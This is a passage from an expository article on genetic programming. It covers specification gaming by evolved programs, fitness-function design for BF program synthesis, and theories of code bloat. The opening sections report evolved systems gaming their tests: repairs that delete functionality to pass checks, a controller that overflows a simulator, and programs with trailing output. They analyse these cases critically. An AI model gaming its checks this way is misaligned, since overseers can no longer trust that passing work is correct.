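| Tic-tac-toe | Why the opponent lost | No | Probably higher |
| Digital organisms | Behaviour outside the test | No | Higher |

The libtiff repairs are the closest match to "hi". The sorting repair also belongs with them because its tests, though they read every number, checked only whether the output was in order. The PHP crashes fit too, except that the unchecked part was in the program's exit status.

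A test that compares a program's whole output still needs reliable answers to compare it with, as the case of the deleted answers shows. In the aircraft case, reading more of the controller's output would not have helped, because the simulator had already used the braking commands to calculate a false result. The organisms are an intermediate case. Their test sampled behaviour in only one place, which is similar to reading only the first characters of an output, but behaviour has no fixed length, so a test could not simply read to the end.

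The property in the last column affects how fast an exploit spreads. A program with trailing output ties with an exact one, but a controller that overflows the simulator beats any controller that brakes properly, because real braking always causes some stress. Selection therefore favours the overflow exploit over the intended solution, even when both are in the population.

### Krakovna's public list

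The computer scientist Victoria Krakovna maintains a broader collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which combines several existing lists and lets anyone submit more examples through a form. Her definition includes evolutionary algorithms that game the fitness function, as well as systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. She screens submissions for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A sorting program that returns nothing easily meets that standard, but it is less clear whether a program that prints the right word and then keeps printing does.

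Krakovna's list helps readers find cases and compare them in a common format. Lehman's collection was one of her sources, so the list is not independent of the *Artificial Life* article. A GenProg story that appears in both, and in Weimer's talk, is one incident reported three times.

### How often it happens

One well-documented case is enough to refute the general claim that a program passing all its tests must do its job, and the collections contain many such cases. They also show that the gaps in tests take several forms and that experienced researchers failed to foresee them.

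The recorded cases don't show how often such gaps affect an experiment. Lehman and colleagues started with 90 submissions from an unknown number of experiments and chose the ones they found most striking. Nobody submits a story about a run in which nothing odd happened, which makes exploits look more common than they are. But some exploits are also missing from the collection because nobody noticed them, and others may have seemed too dull to submit. Lehman and colleagues add that researchers usually publish only their final, successful experiments. The collection doesn't show which of these biases is stronger.

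Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the number and variety of examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but the inference is weak, because a large field could produce 90 surprising results even if such results were rare. They suggest surveying practitioners next, but note that a survey would still depend on self-reports.

Calculating how often such exploits occur requires examining every result in a defined set, including the unremarkable ones. Qi and colleagues did this for three repair systems, but only for repairs the systems had accepted. They first checked whether each repair gave correct outputs on the inputs used to approve it, and then whether it fixed the defect.

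| System | Repairs examined | Right on all approval inputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

About 73% of GenProg's accepted repairs failed on the same inputs used to test them, and only about 1% were correct. Of the 110 that gave the right outputs, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. RSRepair, which uses random search instead of evolution, had similar problems, which suggests that the problem came more from the checks than from the evolutionary method. These percentages shouldn't be treated as general rates for evolved programs, because they come from one benchmark and most of GenProg's 414 repairs were for PHP and libtiff, whose checks were faulty.

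Qi and colleagues also corrected the checks, added tests that exposed the bad repairs, and reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced an incorrect repair. It found 13 new repairs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. GenProg may have failed because it could not construct most of the correct repairs from the changes available to it. The score may also have hindered it, because only one test failed at the start for most defects, so a candidate got no credit for a partial repair.

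In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, partly defend repairs that remove functionality. They accept that any set of tests is incomplete, but argue that requiring repairs to match the human developer's fix is probably too strict. One GenProg repair for the directory server OpenLDAP limited request tags to 127, which made no practical difference because only 30 tags exist. In another experiment, a repair closed a security hole in PHP but disabled single-character replacement in text. On 12,000 recorded requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero.

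That defence works for a feature nobody uses, or for an emergency in which a disabled feature is better than an open security hole. It doesn't justify most of the repairs that Qi and colleagues rejected. They had a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect repair they analysed, so they didn't rely only on comparison with the developer's fix. One repair left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files, and another reopened a libtiff security hole that could let an attacker run code.

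## Checking the output exactly

If the task is to print a fixed text, the designer knows the whole correct output, so the score can check all of it. Becker and Gottschlich did this for "I love all humans" by adding an output-length bonus of up to 10 points to the plain character score. The evolved program prints those 17 characters and then crashes, which stops it from printing anything else.

### Ten points for the right length

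The plain score for a 17-character text has a maximum of 17 × 256 = 4,352. Becker and Gottschlich set the target fitness 10 points higher, at 4,362, and gave each program a percentage of the 10 points depending on how close its output came to the right length. For a target of *n* characters and an output of *L* characters, the simplest formula that fits this description is

bonus = 10 × (1 − |*L* − *n*| / *n*), or 0 if that is negative

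An output of 17 characters gets all 10 points, one of 16 or 18 gets 9.4, and one of 34 or more gets none.

A program can score 4,362 only if every character and the length are right, because neither part of the score can make up for a shortfall in the other. The stopping rule therefore now checks for exact output. A program that prints the whole text plus one extra character scores 4,361.4, so the search continues.

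This works only if the designer raises the target fitness along with the score. Suppose the wanted text is "hi" and the target stays at 512. A program that prints "hj" would get 511 points for its characters and 10 for its length, so the search would return it as a solution.

Becker and Gottschlich leave some details of the formula open. If the bonus can go below zero, each surplus character subtracts another 10/*n* points without limit, and the 153-character program for "hi" scores −233 points instead of 512. Rounding could also matter, because AI Programmer is written in C#, which drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another. A version of the formula that overlooked this would give 10 points for the exact length and none for a near miss. All these versions have the same maximum, which only an output of the right length can earn, so the stopping rule works in each of them,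 but they guide the search differently.

### A surplus character that costs as much as a missing one

Abolafia and colleagues built the length check into the score itself. Call the program's output *Q*, with *l* values, and the correct output *T*, with *m* values. Each value can be any of *B* numbers, and *B* is 256 for ordinary characters. Their distance between the two outputs comes to

*d*(*Q*, *T*) = *H* + *B* × |*l* − *m*|

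where *H* compares the positions that both outputs have and adds up the differences. They call *H* a Hamming distance, which usually means the number of positions where two strings differ. But they chose it because it shows how many increments or decrements a value still needs, and only a sum of differences does that.

The score is the distance of an empty output minus the distance of the actual one:

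*S* = *B* × *m* − *d*(*Q*, *T*)

Printing nothing therefore scores 0, and only the exact output scores the maximum, *B* × *m*. A wrong character lowers the score by at most 255 points, while a missing or extra one always lowers it by 256.

For the target "hi", the three scores compare as follows. The middle column uses the bonus with a floor at zero.

| Output | Plain score | Plain score with length bonus | Distance score |
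|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h | 256 | 261 | 256 |
| hj | 511 | 521 | 511 |
| hij | 512 | 517 | 256 |
| hi, then 151 more characters | 512 | 512 | −38,144 |
| hi | 512 | 522 | 512 |

The last three outputs tie under the plain score. The bonus separates them by a few points, and the distance score separates them by hundreds or thousands.

The bonus is also the same for all outputs at least twice as long as the target. "hi" followed by two surplus characters gets 512 points, the same as "hi" followed by 151, so a mutation that cuts the surplus from 151 characters to two doesn't raise the score. The distance score improves with every surplus character removed, however many there are.

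Its negative values are awkward for roulette selection, because a program can't have a negative chance of becoming a parent. A designer has to shift the scores up or replace the negative ones with zero. Replacing them with zero brings the plateau back at the same place, because a correct text followed by an equal number of surplus characters scores 0, and so would anything longer.

### Why the size of the bonus hardly matters at the end

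The full length bonus is 10 points out of 4,362, or about 0.2%. Suppose two programs both print "I love all humans", but one adds a single character and the other keeps printing until the interpreter stops it. With the floor at zero, they score 4,361.4 and 4,352. In 1,000 roulette draws between them, the first would be picked about one more time than the second. One letter that is 10 places off in the character code is enough to cancel the entire bonus.

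So selection barely responds to the bonus, and the stopping rule has most of the effect. The search ends before the exact program can become a parent, so the program gains nothing from its advantage.

The bonus also barely reduces the bias towards printing too much. With "hello" as the target, the floored bonus adds 8 points to "hell" and nothing to an endless row of h's, which still scores 230 points more. Under the distance score, "hell" still gets 1,024 points, while the row of h's scores below zero once it reaches 10 characters.

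The effect of a small bonus depends on how the search chooses parents. If it ranks the programs and keeps the better half, a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 500. *SBrain, an extension of BrainF.ck* (Tindall, 2017) describes such a system for an enlarged version of BF. It sorts programs by cost, discards the worse half, and replaces them with offspring made by crossing the better half with variants of the best program. Each missing or surplus value adds 1,024 to the cost, each wrong value adds its distance from the right one, and the search stops when a program reaches a cost of zero.

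Tindall's log of one run, with the target 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, shows the effect of such a heavy penalty:

| Generation | Cost of the best program | Values missing or surplus | Cost from wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,075 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2,052 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1,028 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 34 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns can be worked out from the cost, because the wrong values never add up to anything near 1,024 here. The length was right by generation 11, and the other 1,090 generations went into correcting the values. Between generations 9 and 11, the program got the length right but got worse at the values, going from 4 to 7. AI Programmer's bonus favours getting the characters right before the length, because they are worth hundreds of times more.

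It isn't clear which order is better. A heavy penalty steers the search away from trailing output early, but it also gives very poor scores to programs that print a promising beginning inside a loop that runs too long. The five programs that Becker evolved under the plain score all got their last letters from such loops. These experiments don't include runs of the same task on the same system with both a light and a heavy penalty, so they don't show how much the choice affects the time to a solution.

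"I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations, while "hello world" took 580,900 under the plain score. That difference doesn't settle it either, because "hello world" is six characters shorter, and Becker and Gottschlich found that the time to a solution rose significantly with the length of the text.

### A crash as the stop instruction

The full program for "I love all humans", which Becker published in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Write Self-Modifying/Improving Programs*, has 300 instructions. It runs like this:

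1. `+[>+<+++]` sets the first cell to 1 and then, on each pass, adds 1 to the second cell and 3 to the first. The first cell wraps to zero after 85 passes, because 1 + 85 × 3 = 256. The second cell now holds 85.
2. `+>------------.` sets the first cell to 1, lowers the second from 85 to 73, and prints I.
3. Another 31 increments bring the first cell to 32, the code for a space. It stays at 32 and supplies all three spaces.
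4. The second cell moves up and down through the remaining letters and ends at 115, which prints the final s.
5. The next instruction is `]`, with no opening bracket to match it. The run fails there.

The program has printed exactly 17 characters by then, with 17 print instructions that each run once.

Instruction 209 prints the final s. Instruction 210 is an unmatched bracket, and the 90 instructions after it, including seven more print instructions, never run. The length check prevents extraneous output, but surplus instructions survive as long as they don't print anything. Becker and Gottschlich therefore overstate its effect when they write that it forces a program "without extraneous output instructions".

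Deleting the bracket and everything after it changes nothing, and Becker's trimmed version of 209 instructions leaves out both. Deleting only the bracket would let the program run on into `-+,.`, which reads a character of input and prints it. With that 18th character, the output would fail an exact-output check, so the program needs the bracket to stop it.

BF has no stop instruction, so a program normally ends when it reaches the end of its text. A program with 91 instructions left over must get through them without printing. If those instructions were random, with all eight equally likely, the chance that none of them would be a `.` is about 1 in 190,000, while the chance that the first is a `]`, which can crash the program, is 1 in 8. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, since a program can also skip its surplus instructions or get stuck in a loop that prints nothing. But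 stopping is much easier to evolve when the interpreter keeps the output of crashed programs.

It even puts an exact solution one deletion away from the 153-character program for "hi". That program ends its answer with `++.[+.]`. Deleting the opening bracket leaves `++.+.]`, which prints h, prints i, and crashes on the unmatched closing bracket. This raises the distance score from −38,144 to the maximum of 512.

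Neither trick would work in an interpreter that ignores unmatched brackets, like the one Abolafia and colleagues used for most of their work. The shortened "hi" program would keep running and print another h. The "I love all humans" program would print its 18th character and stay below 4,362 points, so the search would have to continue until it found a harmless ending.

Evolution can also do this. The genetic algorithm of Abolafia and colleagues succeeded on HELLO in about half its runs, helped by scoring that made surplus output easier to eliminate. The HELLO task used only 27 character values, so a perfect output scored 135 and each surplus character reduced the score by 27, a fifth of the total. A mutation that disabled one surplus print instruction therefore raised the score substantially. In AI Programmer, the same mutation would have added about half a point out of 4,362.

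Whether the output is exact therefore depends on the interpreter as well as the program. The 300-instruction program produces the exact output in AI Programmer, prints too much in an interpreter that ignores stray brackets, and doesn't run in one that checks brackets first. The 209-instruction version depends less on the interpreter, but it still needs cells that wrap at 256.

An output check can also accept a program that never finishes. Tindall's search returned a program that output the right five numbers but, according to the log, ran for 128 cycles without halting. That system checked the output when the interpreter stopped running the program, so the check couldn't show what the program would print if it ran longer. A designer who wants the program to finish has to test for that separately, and the simplest way is to reject any program that crashes or hits the interpreter's limit on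 its final run.

### Pass or fail

The strictest score gives 1 point for the exact output and 0 for everything else. A program that prints extra characters after the correct output therefore gets 0. This score needs no weights, but it gives no partial credit to guide the search.

In the first generation, every program would almost certainly score 0. The formula for roulette selection would then divide zero by zero, and a system that handled this by picking parents at random would in effect be searching at random. Abolafia and colleagues ran a random search, and it failed to find a program that printed HELLO in half a billion tries.

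For an easy task, a pass-or-fail score may be enough. In one task, the program had to skip the first sequence in its input and repeat the second. Random search solved this in all 25 runs, after 1.3 million programs on average. Random search doesn't use partial credit, so it would have done just as well with a pass-or-fail score. The published solution, `,[,]-[,.]`, has only nine instructions, so suitable programs are common enough to find by chance.

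Using several test cases also allows partial credit when each case is scored pass or fail. A program that passes 3 of 8 cases scores higher than one that passes 2. This doesn't help when the target output is a fixed text, because there is only one case.

The usual solution is to choose parents by a graded score and decide when to stop by an exact comparison. AI Programmer's bonus does this indirectly, by making the last 10 points of the target fitness depend on the exact test. A designer could instead keep the graded score without the bonus and stop the run when the output exactly matches the target. This avoids the bonus arithmetic and the risk of forgetting to raise the target fitness.

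But the exact comparison only checks programs that the search has already produced. If the search uses the plain score, programs that print the right text and then keep going already have the highest possible score, so the search can improve on them only by chance. A lucky deletion would be enough to fix the "hi" program, but the "hello" program has nested loops and may be many changes away from an exact version, and the plain score doesn't rise for any of those changes. With a graded penalty for surplus output, the score rises as the surplus shrinks, so the search can favor programs that are closer to exact.

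A graded score is useful only if the test cases stay the same. Abolafia and colleagues tried drawing new random test cases during the search for a program that reverses a list, but found solutions only when they used the same five lists throughout, with lengths from 1 to 5. When the cases change, the same program can score well on one set and badly on the next, so a real improvement is hard to tell from an easier test. Fixed cases do increase the risk of overfitting.

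### Measuring closeness by edits

Position-by-position scores penalize shifted text heavily. If the target is "hello world" and a program prints "ello world", every letter is one place too early. The distance score takes off 204 points for the mismatches and 256 for the missing character, leaving 2,356 out of 2,816. A program that prints "ifmmp!xpsme", with every character code one too high, loses only 11 points and gets 2,805.

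Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, ranks these two the other way round. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. "ello world" needs one insertion, while "ifmmp!xpsme" needs 11 replacements. Surplus characters count too, so the 153-character output for "hi" has a distance of 151. Only the exact text has a distance of zero.

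The better measure depends on the language. In BF, the second program may be very close to a solution. If it makes all its letters by raising and lowering a single cell, as most of "I love all humans" does, one extra minus sign before the first letter corrects all 11. The first program may also need only one more print instruction. Edit distance would not show how close the second program may be, and it gives "hj" and "hz" the same error for the target "hi", although j is one step from i and z is 17 steps away. The distance between letters matters much less in a language that can print any letter, or a whole word, with one instruction.

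The best-known benchmark for evolved programs, which Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published in 2015, contains 29 exercises from introductory programming courses and uses edit distance for many of its printing tasks. Graded errors on the training cases guide the search, but a run counts as a success only if the final program has no error on any of them and also passes held-out tests. In one exercise, the program has to print a text with its spaces turned into line breaks and also return the number of remaining characters. The benchmark gives separate errors for the printed text and the returned number, so a correct answer in one doesn't mask a fault in the other.

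Exact comparison can be too strict. A program that prints "hi" and then starts a new line fails, though many users would not notice or mind the difference. If the designer doesn't care about such differences, it's better to remove them from both the output and the target and then require an exact match than to stop checking after the last wanted letter.

### Further bonuses for programs that make choices

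A fixed text is the easier case. For the program that chooses between three texts, Becker and Gottschlich found that comparing the output was not enough to guide the search. Besides giving the bonus for using more memory cells, they recorded which instruction printed each character and took points off when a program reused a print instruction. This penalty favours programs with separate print instructions for separate texts, but it also penalises compact loops such as `[+.]`, even when their output is correct.

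For programs that read input, they suggest awarding points for doing things in the right order, such as asking for input before printing the answer. They warn that the target fitness has to include these points, or the search may return a program that doesn't meet all the requirements.

Adding up bonuses is safe when each has a fixed maximum, like the 10 points for length, and the target score is the sum of the maximums. But if every additional memory cell earned another point without limit, a program could make up for a wrong letter by visiting more cells, and reaching the target would no longer prove that its output was right. Becker and Gottschlich don't say whether they capped the memory bonus. A separate exact comparison at the end would show whether the output was right, regardless of how many bonus points the program had earned.

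Designing such scores by hand is slow, and Gottschlich later looked for a way to avoid it. In *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming* (Mandal, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), he and his co-authors train neural networks to predict the values that an ideal fitness function would give. These predictions can replace the graded part of a score, where an occasional mistake only slows the search, but they're a poor replacement for the stopping rule, where a single mistake makes the search return a wrong program.

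## Why unused code accumulates

The 90 instructions that never run in "I love all humans" are there because the genome had 300 places to fill. In other systems, programs start small and accumulate useless instructions over generations, although nothing forces them to grow. The finished programs look much the same in both cases. Padding in a fixed-length genome needs little explanation, but researchers have argued since the early 1990s about why programs grow when they don't have to.

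### Padding and growth

When a fixed-length genome is longer than the task needs, padding fills the spare places, even if selection doesn't favour it. In "I love all humans", any instructions could fill the 90 places after the crash, and all 8<sup>90</sup> versions (about 2 × 10<sup>81</sup>) would get the same score.

*Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) explains that the genome in Cartesian genetic programming is a fixed-length list in which each gene specifies one component of a network and that component's connections. Components with no path to the output are unused, and the length of the list limits how many there can be.

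*Galop* (2026) presents a linear system that keeps each program in a fixed-capacity buffer and packs the instructions together before sending them to a graphics processor. The empty part of a buffer wastes memory, but it isn't unused code because it contains no instructions.

A variable-length program has no set number of positions to fill, so something else must cause it to grow. Some of this growth is useful, because the small random programs of the first generation may be too short for the task, and the rest is bloat. A program-length bonus can counter bloat, but it doesn't affect padding, because every candidate in a fixed-length system has the same length.

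### What counts as unused

Unused code, which can be deleted without changing the scored behaviour, comes in three kinds:

- The instructions never run, like the 90 after the crash.
- The instructions run, but nothing they do reaches the output, as with the BF pair `><`.
- The instructions change the output only where the score doesn't look, for example by printing trailing output.

A log of which instructions ran during the tests shows which code never runs. Deleting one instruction at a time and rerunning the program can find junk code that does run, but it misses instructions that can only be removed together, such as `><`. Trying every pair in a 100-instruction program takes 4,950 reruns, and trying every group of three takes 161,700.

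*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) distinguishes structurally ineffective code, which has no connection to the output, from semantically ineffective code, which is connected but makes no difference, as when a formula adds zero. Every branch in a tree feeds the one above it, so ineffective code in trees is mostly semantic, which is harder to find than structurally ineffective code.

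### Reading a program backwards

For linear genetic programming, a single pass finds all the structurally unused code. Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf describe the method in their 2007 book on the subject. For a program without loops or branches, it goes like this:

1. List the registers that the score reads. These are the needed registers.
2. Start at the last instruction.
3. If the instruction writes to a needed register, mark it, take that register off the list, and then add the registers that the instruction reads. Otherwise leave it unmarked.
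4. Move up one line and repeat step 3, until there are no lines left. The unmarked instructions are unused.

The example program has four registers, *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>3</sub>. Its inputs start in *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub>, and its score depends on the final value of *r*<sub>0</sub>. The table shows the pass from the bottom line up.

| Line | Instruction | Needed registers on arrival | Marked? | Needed registers afterwards |
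|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *r*<sub>2</sub> = *r*<sub>3</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub> | *r*<sub>0</sub> | No | *r*<sub>0</sub> |
| 3 | *r*<sub>0</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>1</sub> | *r*<sub>0</sub> | Yes | *r*<sub>1</sub> |
| 2 | *r*<sub>3</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub> | *r*<sub>1</sub> | No | *r*<sub>1</sub> |
| 1 | *r*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub> | *r*<sub>1</sub> | Yes | *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> |

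Line 1 adds the inputs and line 3 squares the sum, while lines 2 and 4 are unused. A search for results that no later line reads would miss line 2, because line 4 reads its result. Working backwards from the output shows that line 4 is unused, and therefore that line 2 is too.

If the score also read *r*<sub>2</sub>, the pass would start with two needed registers and mark all four lines.

The method doesn't find semantically unused code. If *r*<sub>3</sub> = *r*<sub>3</sub> − *r*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub> came between lines 1 and 2, they would only add zero to *r*<sub>1</sub>, but the pass would mark both as needed. Loops require repeated passes until the list of needed registers stops changing. BF is even harder to analyze because the cell an instruction changes depends on where earlier loops left the pointer.

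Banzhaf and Bakurov simplify trees by recording each branch's outputs on all the training inputs and finding branches whose outputs match. They replace the largest matching branch with the smallest, and repeat until no matches remain. A tolerance setting also lets them merge branches with nearly the same outputs, though this may make the predictions less accurate. Even with the tolerance at zero, the smaller tree is only guaranteed to match the original on the training inputs, since branches that agree there may differ on other inputs.

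### Growth has to come from somewhere

The average length of a population can rise because longer programs leave more offspring, or because children tend to be longer than their parents. The Price equation, which George Price developed in the early 1970s for evolution in general, separates these two causes. *Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (2024) gives it as

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

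Here *z* is any measurable trait, *w* is fitness, and bars mean population averages. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness.

For programs, let *z* be length. Ordinary crossover swaps code between two parents, so what one child gains the other loses, and the last term averages out to zero. Under fitness-proportional selection, this leaves

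expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) shows how an earlier equation for program size relates to Price's theorem and uses the result to set a length penalty.

Consider a population of four programs:

| Program | Length | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1/6 |
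| B | 10 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 1/3 |
| D | 30 | 2 | 1/3 |

The mean length is 17.5 and the mean fitness is 1.5. The covariance of length and fitness is the average of the four programs' length × fitness products minus the product of the two means, or 30 − 17.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. Dividing this by the mean fitness gives an expected increase of 2.5, so the expected mean length in the next generation is 20. Weighting each length by its chance of selection gives the same answer: 10/6 + 10/6 + 20/3 + 30/3 = 20.

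The calculation is the same whether or not C and D need their extra instructions, so the equation doesn't explain bloat. But it does rule out explanations in which this kind of crossover alone makes programs longer. A theory of bloat has to explain why longer programs leave more offspring. Mutation can be different, because an operator that inserts more instructions than it deletes makes the last term positive, and programs then grow even without selection.

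### Five explanations of bloat

Walter Tackett proposed that useless code spreads by hitchhiking. Crossover copies stretches of code, so a useless piece that happens to sit beside a useful one spreads with it. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Tackett found that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and that no bloat occurred when the search ignored fitness. Both results fit hitchhiking, but the second doesn't distinguish it from the other theories, because the size equation implies no systematic growth without selection under those theories too. Hitchhiking also doesn't explain why the amount of junk increases, since a useful fragment can spread with a little junk as easily as with a lot.

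Unused code can accumulate because it protects working code from crossover. Suppose a program depends on only ten of its instructions, and each child gets exactly one random change. The change hits one of those ten half the time in a 20-instruction program but only 10% of the time in a 100-instruction program, so more of the longer program's children perform as well as their parent. This advantage should disappear if each instruction has its own 1% chance of changing, because the ten instructions then all stay unchanged about 90% of the time, however long the program is.

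*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) tests this prediction with simulated agents that compete for resources. Longer programs did better when mutation could occur only once per program, but the extra code gave no advantage when each instruction could mutate separately. This is strong evidence that protection can cause bloat, because changing the mutation rule removed the benefit, as predicted. However, bloat emerged in a setting where reproduction used no resources. Normally, running the extra code used up limited computing time, and competition eliminated the programs that carried it.

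Soule and Foster's 1998 explanation, removal bias, applies to programs represented as trees. Unused code tends to lie near the ends of the branches, in small subtrees. Replacing one of these subtrees does no harm, and the replacement can be any size, so harmless swaps add code on average. Harmful swaps tend to remove code, but selection discards the children they produce. Naik and Dabhi (2013), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, describe the related idea that changes deep in a tree usually affect fitness less, which favours deeper trees.

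In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their parents in a typical run. About 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 30% were larger, as removal bias predicts. But about 90% of those parents were smaller than average, a much stronger pattern that fits protection better. Removal bias cannot be the general cause, because linear programs also accumulate unused code and have no lower branches.

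Langdon and Riccardo Poli had earlier proposed an explanation based on counting. Any given behaviour has more long versions than short ones, so a search that has stopped improving and only finds new versions of its best program should drift towards longer ones. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) calculates such counts for linear programs that grow without a change in fitness. If a program has *γ* registers and the score depends on *γ*<sub>out</sub> of them, a share (*γ* − *γ*<sub>out</sub>)/*γ* of all possible instructions would be unused if placed after the last effective one.

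In the four-register example, that share is three quarters. With addition, subtraction and multiplication there are 192 possible instructions, and 144 of them don't affect the result if they come at the end. There are 144<sup>10</sup> ways, or about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, to add ten such instructions to the end of the program without changing its output.

The counting argument is weak because crossover doesn't draw evenly from all possible programs. Stephen Dignum and Poli showed that repeated tree crossover without selection strongly favours short programs, and they built the fifth explanation, crossover bias, on this result. Crossing two trees of 15 nodes might give one of 3 and one of 27. The average is still 15, but the tree of 3 nodes will almost certainly fail, and selection raises the average by removing it. Crossover then produces more tiny trees, selection removes those too, and the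 average keeps rising.

This theory predicts bloat wherever very small programs are unfit. It also predicts faster growth if crossover reshuffles the population before selection acts, and Banzhaf and Bakurov report that Dignum and Poli demonstrated this. Langdon's tree sizes fairly closely matched the distribution predicted by theory for crossover alone, including the long tail of small trees, though the difference was statistically significant. Protection, removal bias and crossover bias are compatible explanations, since each can add to the covariance between length and fitness in the same population.

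### Runs of up to 100,000 generations

Most experiments stop once the search finds a solution, but Langdon kept his running to see what happens when there is nothing left to improve. He evolved trees of logical operations to act as a six-input multiplexer and tested each tree on all 64 possible inputs. The main runs used populations of 500 trees, with crossover but no mutation. They stopped after 10,000 generations, or earlier if crossover produced a tree of more than a million nodes.

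In one typical run, all 500 trees first had a perfect score in generation 312. The trees kept growing, but not steadily. When every tree had the same fitness, selection was random, and the average size sometimes fell. The counting argument predicts a drift towards longer programs at this stage, so the falls are evidence against its simplest form.

About two thirds of later generations had at least one tree with a lower score, and these trees tended to be small, so removing even one tended to raise the average size. If the average tree has 100,000 nodes and the only unfit one has 50,000, removing it raises the average by about 100 nodes, or 0.1%. If that happened in each of a thousand generations, and chance variation cancelled out, the trees would become 2.7 times as large.

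The working part of a tree stayed small. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which only 111 affected the output. These lay around the root, and the branches beyond them ended in subtrees that give the same answer on every test, which Langdon calls constants.

Constants arise because logical operations lose information. Langdon measures the variety in a subtree's 64 answers as −64(*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q*) bits, where *p* is the share of true answers and *q* the share of false ones. A single input is true half the time, so its variety is 64 bits. Joining two inputs with AND gives an answer that is true a quarter of the time, which reduces the variety to 51.9 bits. After many layers the variety can fall to zero, which makes the subtree a constant.

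A change beneath a constant usually leaves it constant, so it rarely reduces fitness. In Langdon's data for the 500 generations after generation 312, crossover altered 99.6% of children only beneath a constant. Of these children, about 498 per generation, an average of 1.9 lost fitness. Of the two children per generation with changes elsewhere, an average of 0.8 lost fitness. A change elsewhere was therefore about a hundred times as likely to reduce fitness.

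If growth depends on crossover damaging working code, it should fade once such damage becomes rare. Suppose a tree has *s* nodes, of which *c* are working code. A random crossover point hits working code with probability *c*/*s*, so a population of *N* trees has about *Nc*/*s* such hits per generation. When *s* is much larger than *N* × *c*, almost every child is fit, so selection removes almost nothing and size changes at random until some trees are small enough to be vulnerable again. Langdon therefore proposes *N* × *c* as a rough limit to bloat. For one of the main runs, where working code averaged 497 nodes, the limit is 248,500 nodes.

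Langdon tested the idea in ten runs with 50 trees, no size limit and up to 100,000 generations. He expected a limit of about 25,000 nodes, and the median of the average tree size was reasonably close, at 42,507. But the largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, so the limit is better seen as a level that sizes fall back towards than as a ceiling. He did not measure the working code in these runs, and only two of the ten solved the task.

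### A search that did not bloat

Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, tested whether unused code is useful by removing crossover. Their system keeps a grammar from one generation to the next instead of a population. The grammar is a set of rules for building formulas, and each rule has a weight. In each generation, the system builds 500 new formulas, choosing rules with probabilities proportional to their weights. It then raises the weights of the rules in the two best formulas by 0.1% per formula and lowers those in the two worst by about the same proportion.

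The task was to rediscover the law for how far a spring and a damper, connected in parallel, stretch over time under a constant force:

*u*(*t*) = (*F*/*K*)(1 − *e*<sup>−*Kt*/*C*</sup>)

where *F* is the force, *K* the stiffness of the spring and *C* the strength of the damper. Ratle and Sebag compared their system with standard genetic programming, giving each 2 million fitness evaluations per run. Formula size stayed almost constant in the grammar system over 20 runs. In the standard system it dropped at first and then rose exponentially.

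Ratle and Sebag reasoned that if unused code is useful in itself, a search without crossover should either produce it anyway or perform much worse. Programs didn't grow in their search without crossover. A version with separate weights for each level of the tree found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler version with one set of weights never found it, though they say even this version was more efficient than grammar-based genetic programming with crossover.

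These results show that a search can work without accumulating junk. They don't show that junk is useless in ordinary genetic programming, because a system without crossover has nothing to protect its formulas from. They fit protection, removal bias and crossover bias equally well, since all three depend on crossover. The counting argument explains them less well, because long formulas outnumber short ones here too, yet sizes did not drift upwards. But the rule weights may have made long formulas unlikely.

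### Does unused code help the search?

Unused code can help a program leave intact copies of itself without helping the search find a better program. Much of the dispute over unused code comes from treating these as the same benefit.

One argument for keeping unused code is the protection already described. Peter Angeline, an early researcher in the field, argued that introns give crossover harmless places to cut and that suppressing them might damage the search. *The Struggle for Existence* mentions another possible benefit, called preadaptation, in which code with no present use becomes useful later. Langdon's long runs offer little support for such a reserve. His trees could have stored spare copies of the whole solution, but for several thousand generations they contained almost exactly one copy each. However, the task was already solved in these runs, so they provide little evidence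 about searches that have not yet found a solution.

Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that code which protects a program from damage also makes the program harder to improve. If 99 of every 100 changes fall on unused code, most children behave exactly like their parents, and the search mostly re-evaluates behavior it has already scored.

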